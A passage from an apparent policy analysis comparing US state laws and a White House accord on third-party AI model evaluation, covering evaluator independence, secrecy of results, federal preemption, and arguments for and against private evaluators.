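| Evaluator's pay tied to the client | Yes, but not to the result | Yes, but not to the result | Yes, but not to the result | Yes; other terms unclear |
| Secret results | Partly; the developer publishes a redacted report | Yes, unless the company publishes | Yes, unless the company publishes | Unclear |

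None of the four combines a low standard with a legal shield, which would be the most dangerous pairing. A bill introduced in Ohio's legislature could change that by giving developers that use a licensed evaluator the presumption of reasonable care that California dropped. Whether the bill would harm the public depends on how strict the evaluators were.

The Illinois law has some protection against being replaced by weaker federal rules. A developer can follow designated federal rules instead of the state's only if they also require independent audits and are at least substantially equivalent. California and New York have similar provisions without the audit condition, according to Morrison Foerster. The White House accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't legally require anything. Congress could still override the Illinois law directly, which would end the only compulsory audits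 among these arrangements.

Every arrangement in the table lets the developer choose and pay its evaluator, so none adopts the main lesson of the Gujarat trial.

### The case for private evaluators

Supporters of private evaluation say governments are too slow. AI companies can change a model in weeks, while a law may take years. Hadfield and Freedman argue that the government should set the outcomes and let private evaluators keep improving the tests. This is a good argument for keeping the details of tests out of legislation, but California's approach is not especially fast. The state's agency has until 2028 to write the criteria for evaluators and until 2029 to open the register.

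Private organisations can also pay for experts whom governments struggle to recruit, and several have found things that companies or governments did not. Hadfield and Freedman cite FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, as a private organisation that uses its expertise under public supervision. In their account, private bodies succeeded at technical coordination but needed the state for binding standards, liability rules and licences. By that measure, SB 813 is incomplete because it approves evaluators without setting any outcome for them to verify.

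Freedman also has a stake in the idea, because he runs Fathom, the organisation that California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of the bill. He and Hadfield acknowledge, though, that private governance falls short on its own. In Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency similarly argues that self-regulation can work but needs the government's involvement.

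Having several evaluators also prevents any single public body from controlling what people learn about AI models. When the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, no other federal tester was there to take over. A president would find it harder to silence five private evaluators, particularly if some were abroad. But a developer can also silence an evaluator by writing secrecy into the contract, and neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 prevents that. Private evaluators would be a much better safeguard against political control if the law gave them the right to publish their main findings.
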